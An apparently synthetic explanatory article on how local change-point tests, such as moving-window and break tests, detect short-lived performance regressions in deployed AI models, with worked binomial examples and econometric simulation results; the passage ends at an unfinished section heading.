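# Detecting brief regressions in deployed AI models with local change-point tests

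## What a brief regression is and how it appears in a series of scores

A brief regression is a short-lived worsening of a deployed AI system's behaviour. For example, a language model that usually solves 58% of a set of programming tasks might, after an update, solve only 38% for three days and then return to 58%. People who relied on it during those days would get worse work, but its average score over the quarter would hardly change. Local change-point tests are statistical methods for finding such episodes. They examine a short stretch of the record at a time, whereas a test on the average combines the whole period into one number.

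Hosted models are prone to brief regressions because they can change without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) explains that a provider can alter a model's weights, safety policies or servers without changing the address that customers' software calls. In the paper's small check of seven Claude models, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. This single result is weak evidence that the model changed, since the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Statistical methods are needed to tell a real change from that ordinary variation.

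Economists faced a similar problem earlier when judging forecasts. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) reviews cases in which forecasters' accuracy changed over time. For example, the Federal Reserve's forecasts of US output growth were roughly accurate from 2003 to 2007, but it then badly underestimated the recession. Rossi recommends local measures of performance over averages. Several of the tests in later sections come from this literature.

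### From answers to scores

Monitoring a model requires turning its answers into numbers. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) gives the general form, in which a scoring rule maps each interaction (a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows) to one number. That number may represent correctness, safety, refusal or agreement with a human correction. The numbers in time order are the score series. For a programming task, a simple rule is to run the code against its tests and record 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The share of ones in a day is that day's pass rate.

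Scores can also be based on token probabilities. A token is the word or word fragment that a model produces at one step. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the probabilities that models gave for a single token to track 189 model endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months.

The interval between scores matters as much as the detection rule. Chen and Wu (2025), in *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series*, simulate a series with a disturbance from time 52 to time 57 and show that averaging the series over every 5 or every 10 points smooths the disturbance away. A daily pass rate similarly smooths away a fault that lasts a few hours. If the team runs all its tasks in one morning batch, a fault confined to the afternoon doesn't affect the scores at all.

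### The running example

A team gives its deployed model 50 programming tasks a day for 80 days and records the daily pass rate. The usual rate is 58%. On days 41, 42 and 43, a fault lowers it by 20 percentage points, to 38%, and on day 44 it returns to 58%. The team should expect 29 passes on a healthy day and 19 on a faulty one.

A healthy model will not pass exactly 29 tasks every day, and the amount of scatter follows from the pass/fail scoring. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. A task with pass probability p scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent tasks add up, and dividing the total by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². The daily rate therefore has variance p(1 − p)/n. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly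 worse*, use this binomial formula for a model's accuracy on a benchmark. With the numbers of the example:

0.58 × 0.42 / 50 ≈ 0.00487, and √0.00487 ≈ 0.070

The daily noise is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which here is about 7 percentage points. It is almost the same on the faulty days, at 6.9 points.

Although the drop is nearly three times the noise, scores from healthy and faulty days still overlap. A healthy day has 23 passes or fewer about 6% of the time, so the 77 healthy days should include four or five such days. A faulty day has 23 passes or more about 15% of the time, so one day's score isn't enough to tell reliably whether that day was healthy or faulty.

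The formula assumes that each day's tasks are a fresh, independent draw from a large pool; repeating the same 50 tasks makes the noise smaller. The example also treats the baseline (the 58% and the 7 points of noise around it) as known, but a real team has to estimate both from earlier scores, and the level itself changes over time. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. A team that always switched to the newest model could see its baseline rise in much less than 80 days.

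### Null hypothesis, size and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which is that nothing has changed. In the example, the null hypothesis is that the pass rate was 58% on all 80 days. The test computes one number from the scores, called the statistic, and rejects the null hypothesis (raises an alarm) when the statistic crosses a threshold.

A test's performance is described by its size, the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, and its power, the probability of an alarm when a given change has happened. A crude rule that raises an alarm after any day with 19 passes or fewer has a size of about 0.3% on a single healthy day and a power of about 56% on a single faulty day. Raising the threshold to 23 passes increases the power to about 90%, but it also increases the size to about 6%. Many studies fix the size at 5%, which Kübler and colleagues note is only a convention.

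Power means little without the change it refers to, here a 20-point drop seen on one day, and size means little without the period of use. Over 80 healthy days, the rule with the threshold at 19 has a 24% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

*Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (Bastian, Kutta and colleagues, 2025) points out that real series always contain some drift, so a test whose null hypothesis is an exactly constant mean will eventually reject it. The paper instead tests whether the mean stays within a chosen distance of its starting value. For an AI system, this means deciding in advance how many points of decline should trigger an alarm.

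### Comparing two models

Teams often want to know whether one model does worse than another, for example a new version against the old one. They then score both on the same tasks and take the difference. Kübler and colleagues record 1 for a task that only the baseline model solves, −1 for one that only the modified model solves, and 0 when the two agree. The average of these values is the modified model's loss of accuracy.

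Economists call such a difference a loss differential. In *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024) define it as the loss from one forecaster's error minus the loss from the other's at the same date. Their null hypothesis is that its expected value is zero at every date. For a single system with a known baseline, the equivalent is the baseline of 58 minus the day's pass rate, which has an expected value of zero on healthy days and 20 on faulty ones. Tests for economic forecasts therefore apply to a score series, at least formally.

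They also need the long-run variance, which accounts for dependence between days. If a bad day tends to follow a bad day, the errors cancel less in an average than they would if the days were independent, so the ordinary variance understates the noise of that average. The long-run variance is the variance of the average multiplied by the number of observations. In a long, stable series, it equals the variance of one observation plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later ones. (A covariance measures how much two quantities move together.) In the running example, the days are independent, so the long-run variance equals the daily variance. If each day's noise had a correlation of 0.3 with the next day's and none with later days, the long-run variance would be 1.6 times as large, and the noise of a long average about 26% larger. Xie gives reasons to expect dependence in deployed systems,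 including users who adapt to earlier answers and tools that feed results back into later prompts.

### Changes that last and changes that end

A change point is a date when the distribution of the scores (the probabilities of their possible values) changes. A lasting change has one change point, while a brief regression has two, its start and its end. In *Detection and Estimation of Multiple Transient Changes*, Baron and Malov (2021) model a brief change as observations that follow a distribution F up to time a, another distribution G from a + 1 to b, and F again afterwards. In the running example, a is 40, b is 43, and F and G are the distributions of scores on 50 tasks with pass probabilities of 58% and 38%. Baron and Malov's basic set-up assumes that both distributions are known. A monitoring team can learn F from past scores, but it will seldom know G, because it would have to know how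 bad the next fault will be.

There is no natural statistical limit on how long a brief regression can last. Chen and Wu call such an episode a collective anomaly. They require that the series return to its earlier state, but they let the user set the maximum length. Iacone and colleagues' main case is the COVID-19 recession, in which the disturbance covered two or three quarterly observations.

A brief regression leaves less evidence than a lasting one. After a lasting change, each day adds 50 tasks from the worse model, so a weak test can compensate by waiting for more data. A three-day regression yields 150 such tasks, and waiting longer only adds tasks from healthy days. According to Bastian and colleagues, the most common change-point models allow at most one change, after which the series stays at its new level. Results proved for that case do not automatically hold for a temporary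 drop.

### A finished record and a live one

In the retrospective, or offline, setting, the team has all 80 scores and wants to know whether there was a regression and when. In the sequential, or online, setting, the scores arrive one at a time, and after each one the team must use only the scores so far to decide whether to raise an alarm. On day 42, it cannot know whether the drop will end on day 43 or last for months.

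Online methods therefore have their own measure, detection delay, which is the time from the change to the alarm. They also need a different way to control false alarms, since a monitor may run indefinitely. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two such ways in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*. The older one sets the average run length, the mean number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed. The other limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm during monitoring. As *gridcp* (2026) notes, a team can in principle turn an offline test into an online one by rerunning it on the entire sequence after each new score. But each rerun is another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold for a single run is too low for daily use.

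*Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream* (2022) defines power as the probability of an alarm before the change ends, so an alarm after the regression is over does not count. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) also covers uses in which a later detection is acceptable. Both views make sense for an AI service. An alarm on day 45 comes too late to switch back to the old version, but the team can still look for the cause and check the work the model did on the three bad days.

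### Three ways for a fault to be small in an average

A serious fault can have little effect on an average score because the score does not measure it, it affects only a small part of the traffic, or it is brief. Each problem needs a different remedy, and change-point tests address only the last.

*RADE* (2026) gives an example of a fault that a score does not measure. It proposes tracking how often two consecutive versions of a system choose different types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a human. If the new version answers exactly the same requests as the old one but gets them wrong, this statistic stays at zero, so *RADE* advises pairing it with a score for correctness. Similarly, in the running example, if an update makes the model write insecure code that still passes the tests, the pass rate stays at 58% and no analysis of it will find the fault.

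When a fault affects only a narrow slice of tasks, its effect on the overall score is diluted. Chishti and colleagues mention a 2025 fault at Anthropic that misrouted up to 16% of requests. If a fault lowered the pass rate by 20 points on 16% of the tasks and no others, the daily score would fall by 3.2 points, less than half the daily noise. Chishti and colleagues also found a decline limited to one category in their own check, where tasks with structured output got worse while database and authentication functions held steady across models. They used only 25 prompts, each run three to five times, so their result illustrates the pattern but can't show how common it is. Scoring each slice separately would show the full 20-point drop, but the scores would be noisier. Sixteen per cent of 50 tasks is 8 tasks a day, for which the binomial formula gives a daily noise of 17 points.

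Daily scores show the full effect of a short fault. In the running example, the score drops by 20 points on each of the three days, but the average over the 80-day period falls by only 20 × 3/80 = 0.75 points. If the three-day fault also affected only 16% of the tasks, the 80-day average would fall by 0.12 points.

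## Why a test on the whole-period average misses a short drop

A test on the average score can miss a brief regression because the healthy days dilute the drop and because the drop itself can inflate the test's estimate of the noise. Dilution matters most when the daily scores are noisy, while the inflated noise estimate is most harmful when the scores are precise and the drop is deep, which is when one would expect the test to work best. The standard test that economists use to compare forecasts has both problems.

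### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate. It uses the average loss differential d̄ over T dates and an estimate σ̂² of the long-run variance:

t = √T · d̄ / σ̂

The estimated standard error of the average is σ̂/√T, so t is the number of standard errors between the average and zero. If the two forecasts are equally accurate and the record is long, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A two-sided 5% test therefore rejects when |t| exceeds 1.96. A team that only cares about declines can use a one-sided 5% test, which rejects when t exceeds 1.645.

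Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, describes the test as almost embarrassingly simple. It needs only the loss differentials, so it works even for a third party's proprietary model that the analyst cannot inspect. A team that monitors a hosted language model is in the same position. The test assumes that the loss differential has a constant mean and variance, and that the covariance between its values on two dates depends only on how far apart the dates are. Diebold regards this assumption as a useful approximation that the analyst should check, for example by plotting the series and testing it for breaks. A brief regression violates the assumption because it changes the mean.

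Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (published in *Econometrica* in 2006), generalize the test. They evaluate a whole forecasting method, which includes the model, how the forecaster estimates it and the stretch of past data used, and they let the distribution of the data change over time. Their unconditional null hypothesis is that the expected loss differential is zero. Their conditional null hypothesis is that it is zero given everything known when the forecasts were made, so nobody could have predicted which forecast would do better.

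The conditional version would help detect a brief regression only if something known beforehand helped predict it. A team that knows when its provider ships updates could test whether scores fall on the days after one. Diebold describes a simple way to do this, which is to regress the loss differential on a constant and the explanatory variable. Without such information, the team has only the unconditional test.

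The unconditional statistic is the same as Diebold and Mariano's. As Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, point out, Giacomini and White's null hypothesis requires a zero mean at every date, while their alternative is that the average over the period differs from zero. A brief regression falls between the two. It clearly violates the null hypothesis on three days, but it moves the average by less than a point. (The test also has problems unrelated to short drops: McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, found that the unconditional version is not always valid, even in large samples.)

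### Dilution

In the running example, the standard error of the 80-day mean is 6.98/√80 = 0.78 points. The mean falls by only 0.75 points, so the expected value of t is 0.75/0.78 = 0.96. A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm if t exceeds 1.645, so it detects the drop only when noise adds at least another 0.68 standard errors, which happens about 25% of the time. A two-sided 5% test detects it about 16% of the time.

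For a drop of θ points lasting m days in a record of T days, the expected statistic is mθ/(σ√T), where σ is the daily noise. If the team knew which three days to look at and averaged only those, the expected statistic would be θ√m/σ, or 5.0 in the example. Averaging over the whole period multiplies this by √(m/T), which is 0.19 for three days out of 80. A longer record lowers the power further, to about 12% for the one-sided test over 365 days. Running more tasks per day would raise the power by reducing σ, but the team would need about 335 tasks a day instead of 50 to reach 80% power over 80 days.

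These figures treat the daily noise as known. When the test has to estimate it, dilution isn't the only reason the test misses a short drop, as a simulation in the first version of Iacone and colleagues' paper shows. Two forecasters measured the same predictor with error, and the error variance of one of them quadrupled for some or all of the 80 observations. The Diebold–Mariano test detected the change in every sample when it affected all 80 observations, in 55% of samples when it affected the last 20, and in 4.7% when it affected only the last one. That decline is consistent with dilution. But when the error variance at the last observation rose eightfold instead of fourfold, the power fell to 3.4%, below the test's 5% size, and dilution can't explain why a larger fault would be harder to detect.

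### How a drop inflates the noise estimate

The test misses a short drop because of the variance estimate in its denominator. This estimate usually measures how far each day's value lies from the whole-period average. A day with a large drop lies far from that average, so it raises the variance estimate as well as the average.

As an extreme case, suppose the loss differential is zero on every day except one, when it has a very large value D.

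- The average is D/T.
- The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, D²/T − D²/T². In a long record this is close to D²/T, so σ̂ is close to D/√T.
- The statistic is √T × (D/T) ÷ (D/√T) = 1.

The size of the one-day drop, D, cancels when the average is divided by its standard error. So however bad the day was, the average is about one standard error from zero (1.006 for 80 days), far short of the threshold. When D is very large, ordinary noise on the other days is too small by comparison to change this.

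Iacone and colleagues prove a general version of this result in the manuscript that they submitted to *The Econometrics Journal*. Their model of the loss differential at date s is

dₛ = δ₁/√T + δ₂Tᵃ·Iₛ + uₛ

The first term is a lasting difference between the forecasts. The second is a shock at a single date, where Iₛ equals 1, and it is absent at all other dates. The last term is noise with long-run variance σ². The exponent a sets how large the shock is in relation to the length of the record. As T grows, there are three cases, in which Z is a standard normal variable:

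- If a < 1/2, t converges to Z + δ₁/σ.
- If a > 1/2, the absolute value of t converges to 1.
- If a = 1/2, t converges to (σZ + δ₁ + δ₂)/√(σ² + δ₂²).

The dividing line is at 1/2 because the shock adds δ₂Tᵃ/√T to the numerator of t and about the square of that to the variance estimate. When a is below 1/2, both contributions vanish as T grows, and the test behaves as if the shock had never happened. It can still detect a lasting difference, but if there is none, its power equals its size. When a is above 1/2, the shock dominates both the numerator and the denominator, even if there is also a lasting difference, and t goes to 1 or −1, as in the hand calculation.

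The middle case is the most useful in practice because it covers shocks of moderate size. When δ₁ = 0 and r = δ₂/σ (the size of the shock divided by σ√T), a one-sided 5% test rejects if Z exceeds 1.645√(1 + r²) − r. As r increases from zero, this threshold falls to a minimum of about 1.31 at r ≈ 0.77, then rises without limit. The test's power against a one-day shock is therefore never more than about 10%, however large the shock. For a two-sided test, the same calculation shows that the power never exceeds 5%.

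### Longer shocks and other variance estimates

The theorem covers a shock at one date. Iacone and colleagues say that a similar argument applies to a few dates, but the limit then depends on how the analyst estimates the long-run variance. They use the Bartlett estimator,

σ̂² = c₀ + 2 × the sum over l from 1 to M of (M − l)/M × cₗ

where c₀ is the sample variance and cₗ is the sample covariance between values l days apart. M, the bandwidth, determines how many of these covariances count. They are there to capture genuine dependence between days. But three bad days in a row look just like dependence, since each lies far from the average on the same side as its neighbours. The covariances therefore inflate the estimate further.

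Repeating the hand calculation with m consecutive days at D gives an average of mD/T. The variance estimate is close to wD²/T, where w is m plus twice the number of pairs of bad days, with each pair weighted according to the distance between its days. The statistic therefore approaches m/√w. For three days and M = 8, two pairs are one day apart, each with weight 7/8, and one pair is two days apart, with weight 6/8. This gives w = 3 + 2 × (1.75 + 0.75) = 8 and a limit of 3/√8 = 1.06. The table gives the limit for other cases, assuming the record is much longer than the shock.

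| Length of shock | Sample variance only | Bartlett, M = 3 | Bartlett, M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 days | 1.73 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 5 days | 2.24 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| 10 days | 3.16 | 1.91 | 1.30 |

If the bandwidth is much longer than the shock, w approaches m² and the limit is 1, as for a single-day shock. With the sample variance alone, the limit is √m, so a very deep three-day drop would just pass the one-sided threshold of 1.645, and a four-day drop would pass the two-sided threshold of 1.96.

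Leaving out the covariances produces false alarms when scores are dependent. In Iacone and colleagues' simulations with no difference between the forecasts and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring observations, the nominal 5% test rejected 11.8% of the time with M = 3 and 7.0% with M = 8, where they also used a stricter threshold designed for long bandwidths. A long bandwidth protects against false alarms but makes a short, deep drop harder to detect.

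The drop in the running example is far from enormous, but the effect is already visible. The true daily variance is 48.7 squared points. The three bad days raise the expected sample variance to about 63, which reduces the power of the one-sided test from 25% to about 18%. With the Bartlett estimator and M = 8, the expected estimate is about 84 and the power about 12%. (These two power figures treat the variance estimate as equal to its expected value.)

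Econometricians knew of a similar problem with longer changes. Harvey and colleagues show that when the mean of the loss differential varies over the period, the standard estimate of the long-run variance exceeds the true value by an amount that grows with the bandwidth. In one of their simulations, 75 independent observations with a noise variance of 1 had a mean that moved from −0.5 to 0.5, so the two forecasts were equally good on average. The standard test, with a nominal size of 5%, rejected in only 0.2% of samples. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, find that outliers have similar effects to a varying mean. *Prewhitened Long-Run Variance Estimation Robust to Nonstationarity* (2021) describes the resulting loss of power as a long-standing problem, in which a test's power can fall as the change gets larger.

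Both of these works propose variance estimators that allow for such changes, and so do Harvey and colleagues, who subtract a local average from each observation instead of the whole-period average. In their simulation, this restored the test's size to 4.7%. It is less clear how much it would help with a three-day drop. Their theory covers changes that last for a fixed share of the record, and with their recommended settings, the local average for an 80-day record spreads over about a week. I estimate from the weights in that average that it would follow only about a third of a three-day drop, and the other two thirds would still count as noise.

 

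### Simulated shocks of one and three periods

Iacone and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated records of 80 observations, with 10,000 records for each setting. The noise was independent and normal, with a variance of 1.8 (a standard deviation of 1.34). They added a lasting difference, a shock, or both, always in favour of the same forecaster. The table shows how often the two-sided 5% Diebold–Mariano test rejected. Differences and shocks are in multiples of the noise's standard deviation.

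| Lasting difference | Shock | 1 period, M = 3 | 1 period, M = 8 | 3 periods, M = 3 | 3 periods, M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 0 | 3.9 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 9.7 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0 | 19 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 98.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 99.0% | 98.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 33.5% | 0.6% |
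| 0.5 | 39 | 31.9% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 39 | 100% | 99.7% | 28.1% | 0% |

The drop in the running example is 2.9 times the daily noise and lasts three days, so it falls between the first two rows. A two-sided Diebold–Mariano test would detect it at most about 5% of the time, no more often than it raises a false alarm. The 25% calculated earlier is a best case that assumes the team knows both the noise and the direction of the change.

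In the lower rows, the test with M = 8 has 98.1% power to detect a lasting difference of half the noise. Adding a three-period shock of 19 times the noise reduces the power to 0.6%, even though the shock favours the forecaster who was already better. The shock increases the average difference between the forecasters, but it increases the noise estimate by a larger factor.

A one-period shock is more likely to hide a lasting difference in a shorter record. With a lasting difference of 1.0 and a one-period shock of 39, the test with the longer bandwidth had 99.7% power with 80 observations but only 1.7% with 40.

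### The GDP example

Iacone and colleagues chose these settings to resemble a real comparison of two nowcasts (estimates for the current quarter) of US nominal GDP. One was the median answer in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The other was a naive rule that GDP would stay at its last known value. The rule ignores inflation and normal growth, so the survey should be much more accurate, and from 2000 to 2019 it was. The Diebold–Mariano statistic, which is negative when the survey does better, was −5.76, far beyond the critical value of −2.26.

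The first three quarters of 2020 then brought the COVID-19 recession and the start of the recovery. The survey's advantage increased because it followed these swings fairly well and the naive rule did not. Yet including those quarters shrank the statistic to −1.75, which is no longer significant.

The root mean square errors in the manuscript show that adding three quarters to the other 80 moved the average difference in squared error from about −1.3 to −3.2, further in the survey's favour. But the standard error implied by the statistic rose roughly eightfold, from about 0.22 to 1.8, so the test on all 83 quarters missed a difference that was clear in the 80.

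The first version of the paper, from May 2024, reports a fall from −7.27 to −1.92 for the same comparison. It used a shorter bandwidth, but the choice doesn't affect the conclusion. *Comparing predictive ability in the presence of instability* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2026), published in *The Econometrics Journal*, recommends that forecasters leave short periods of high instability out of the pooled comparison. This is good advice for an AI team checking whether a new version is generally better than the old one, but a team checking whether the service had a bad week needs to test the excluded days separately.

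### What changes when scores have a floor

GDP forecast errors have no fixed upper limit, but a pass rate of 58% can fall by at most 58 points, which limits how much a drop can inflate the noise estimate. By the theorem, a one-day shock inflates the estimate seriously when it is large compared with σ√T, which is 6.98 × √80 = 62 points in the running example. Even if the model failed every task that day, the drop would be smaller than 62 points, so dilution is the main problem for a single bad day.

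The general condition follows from the binomial formula. If the usual pass rate is p and the team runs n tasks a day, the largest possible one-day drop, p, divided by σ√T is

√( (n/T) × p/(1 − p) )

For a pass rate near one half, this exceeds 1 when each day has more tasks than the record has days. Iacone and colleagues make a related point about economic data, where the danger is greater in short quarterly records than in long financial ones. For AI scores, the number of tasks per day matters as much as the number of days.

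Some short drops are large enough to stand out from the noise in the whole-period average. For a check that the model normally passes 95% of the time, such as producing valid JSON, the ratio of drop to noise is 3.4 with 50 tasks a day over 80 days, because the noise is small and the pass rate has far to fall. A drop that lasts several days is also easier to detect, since with a long bandwidth its effect depends on its depth times the number of days. In the earlier example, three days of total failure add up to 174 points, compared with 62 points of noise. If the team knew the true noise, a one-sided test on the 80-day average would detect such an outage about 87% of the time. With the Bartlett estimate and M = 8, the test would detect it only about 5% of the time.

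Running more tasks fixes dilution but makes inflation worse. With 5,000 tasks a day, the daily noise falls from 7.0 points to 0.70. The table compares the two cases for the usual 20-point drop on three of 80 days, using a one-sided 5% test and setting each variance estimate to its expected value.

| | 50 tasks a day | 5,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the 80-day mean | 0.78 points | 0.078 points |
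| Power with the true noise known | 25% | nearly 100% |
| Power with the sample variance | 18% | about 70% |
| Power with Bartlett, M = 8 | 12% | nearly 0% |

With 5,000 tasks, the average lies almost ten true standard errors below the baseline, but only 1.1 standard errors below it by the Bartlett estimate. A hundred times as much data has made the test worse. The three-day fault can also hide a small lasting decline. If a new version were 0.3 points worse every day, the test with 5,000 tasks would detect it about 99% of the time. If the fault also occurred, the detection rate would fall to about 25%.

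Real scores are probably less precise than the binomial formula suggests for 5,000 tasks, because the mix of requests and the baseline vary from day to day. If that variation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the daily noise would be 2.1 points and σ√T about 19, so inflation would start later than in the table. It would still matter here, because the three days of the fault add up to 60 points.

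A team can avoid inflation by estimating the noise from earlier days that it knows were healthy. With 5,000 tasks and purely binomial noise, this would restore the power to nearly 100%. With 50 tasks, the power would recover only to 25%, because the test still dilutes the drop by averaging the three bad days with the 77 good ones.

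## Searching the record with moving windows and break tests

Averaging over a few days at a time reduces this dilution, because three bad days make up a large part of a short window. But a team that doesn't know when the fault happened has to try many windows, and each one is another chance to mistake noise for a fault. A good local test therefore needs windows short enough to isolate the drop and a threshold high enough to limit false alarms across all the windows tried.

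### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed a moving-window version of the Diebold–Mariano test, called the fluctuation test. It has five steps:

1. Choose a window of k dates, where k is a fixed fraction κ of the T dates in the record. With 80 days and κ = 0.1, the window is 8 days.
2. Estimate the long-run variance σ̂² from the whole record.
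3. At each position of the window, add up the loss differentials inside it and divide the sum by σ̂√k. The result is a Diebold–Mariano statistic for those k dates, except that the noise estimate comes from the whole record.
4. Take the largest absolute value over all positions.
5. Reject the null hypothesis of equal accuracy at every date if this maximum exceeds a critical value.

The usual critical value of 1.96 would be much too low, because it applies to a single window chosen in advance. If nothing has changed and the record is long, the statistic behaves like the change in a Brownian motion (a random walk in continuous time) over a stretch of length κ, divided by √κ. Giacomini and Rossi simulated many such paths, recorded the maximum of each, and took the value that only 5% of the maxima exceeded. This value is about 3.4 for κ = 0.1 and 3.0 for κ = 0.3. Shorter windows need a higher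 value because more of them fit side by side in the record, so noise has more separate chances to produce a large maximum.

Rossi gives an example in which moving windows reveal a bias that the full-period average hides. The Federal Reserve and a panel of professional forecasters both predicted too little US inflation in the 1970s and too much for the next two decades. A test on the whole period found no bias in either set of forecasts, with p-values of about 0.8, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A windowed version of the test rejected the hypothesis of unbiased forecasts for both.

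Those biases lasted for years, so the fluctuation test suits them better than it would a three-day fault. Krueger's R implementation accepts windows from 10% to 90% of the record, with 50% as the default. To use a three-day window, a team would have to cut its record to 30 days or fewer.

### When the window is longer than the drop

A window that is much longer than the drop dilutes it in the same way as the whole-period average. If a drop of θ points lasts m days and falls entirely inside a window of k days, the expected statistic is

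mθ/(σ√k)

In the running example, the expected value of the test statistic is 5.0 for a 3-day window, 3.0 for 8 days, 1.8 for 24 days and 1.4 for 40 days, compared with 0.96 for the whole record. Even if the team knows the true noise, the expected value is slightly below the critical value of 3.4 for the 8-day window and far below the critical value of 3.0 for the 24-day window.

The fluctuation test also inherits the inflated noise estimate, since it uses the same σ̂ as the global test. For a very deep drop, its statistic approaches the limit calculated earlier for the global test, divided by √κ. With the Bartlett estimator and M = 3, the global limit is 1.00 for a one-day shock and 1.19 for a three-day shock, which gives the following limits for the fluctuation test:

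| | 10% window | 30% window |
|---|---|---|
| One-day shock | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Three-day shock | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Critical value | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The test statistic ends up above its critical value only with the 10% window and a three-day shock. In the other three cases, the test loses all its power as the shock grows. A longer bandwidth would remove most of the margin in the first case.

Simulations by Iacone and colleagues closely match this calculation. They ran the fluctuation test with M = 3 on the same simulated records of 80 observations as the Diebold–Mariano test. The table shows how often the fluctuation test rejected the null hypothesis, with differences and shocks again in multiples of the noise's standard deviation.

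| Lasting difference | Shock | 1 period, 10% window | 1 period, 30% window | 3 periods, 10% window | 3 periods, 30% window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 3.9 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 16.6% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 9.7 | 4.5% | 0.5% | 79.1% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 19 | 8.7% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 78 | 0.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 55.3% | 88.8% | 55.3% | 88.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 46.0% | 58.4% | 99.4% | 40.3% |
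| 0.5 | 19 | 59.7% | 21.5% | 100% | 1.3% |

The 30% window detects lasting differences better than the 10% window, but a short shock masks the difference, as it does in the global test. The 10% window reliably detects large shocks that last three periods, but hardly ever detects one-period shocks. In another simulation, modelled on the GDP comparison, the 10% window rejected the null hypothesis every time, while the 30% window rejected it 1.3% of the time.

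The drop in the running example, 2.9 times the noise for three days, falls between the first two rows. If it came at the end of the record, where Iacone and colleagues put their shocks, the 10% window would detect it less than 17% of the time. Detection is somewhat more likely in the middle of the record, because six 8-day windows contain all three bad days, compared with one at the end.

With independent noise and no change, the false alarm rates were 1.7% for the 10% window and 3.6% for the 30% window, both below the intended 5%. When neighbouring observations had a correlation of 0.5, the rates rose to 7.2% and 14.5%. Iacone and colleagues were surprised that the longer window did worse, because Giacomini and Rossi's simulations had found the opposite.

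### Tests that look for a break

A break test splits the record at a date and checks whether the average differs between the two sides. Giacomini and Rossi's other proposal, the one-time reversal test, is a break test. For each possible date, it adds the square of the whole-period Diebold–Mariano statistic to a squared, scaled difference between the averages before and after the date. The test statistic is the largest of these sums over the middle 70% of the record. Rossi recommends this test for a large, abrupt switch in which one model overtakes the other, and the fluctuation test for small, continuous changes.

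Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, criticize both tests and recommend two older break tests instead. The simpler one, sup-Wald, computes for each date t

W(t) = (SSR − SSR₁ − SSR₂)/σ̂²

SSR is the sum of squared deviations from the average of the whole record. SSR₁ and SSR₂ are the same sums for the dates up to t and after t, each measured from its own average. A large W(t) means two averages fit the record much better than one. The test takes the largest W(t) over the permitted dates. UDmax allows up to five breaks. For each number of breaks, it finds the placement that most improves the fit and divides that improvement by the number of breaks. It then takes the largest result.

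Both tests estimate the noise from deviations around the separate averages, so a lasting change does not inflate the estimate. In Martins and Perron's simulations, the relative accuracy of two forecasts changed for good one third of the way through the record. Even as the change got larger, the power of the fluctuation test rose no higher than about 90% with a 30% window and 37% with a 70% window. The one-time reversal test reached about 60%, while UDmax quickly approached 100%. Martins and Perron attribute the better power that Giacomini and Rossi reported to a noise estimate that ignored correlation between dates. That shortcut risks false alarms, because using too few covariances pushed the false alarm rate of all the tests to nearly 70% when neighbouring loss differentials had a correlation of 0.75.

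The choice can also change a practical conclusion. Rossi reports that an interest-rate model forecast the pound-dollar exchange rate better than a random walk did in the mid-1980s, but not later. Martins and Perron repeated Giacomini and Rossi's version of the comparison with a noise estimate that allowed for correlation. The sup-Wald and UDmax tests strongly rejected constant relative accuracy, but the interest-rate model was no longer significantly better in any period.

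The null hypothesis of these break tests is that the average loss differential is constant, whatever its value, so they can't detect a new version that is worse by the same amount every day. Martins and Perron suggest running the break test first and, if it does not reject, a test on the average. They put the size of this procedure at slightly below 5%, but that figure includes only false alarms from the second test. If the two tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 10%.

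### Why trimming hides short episodes

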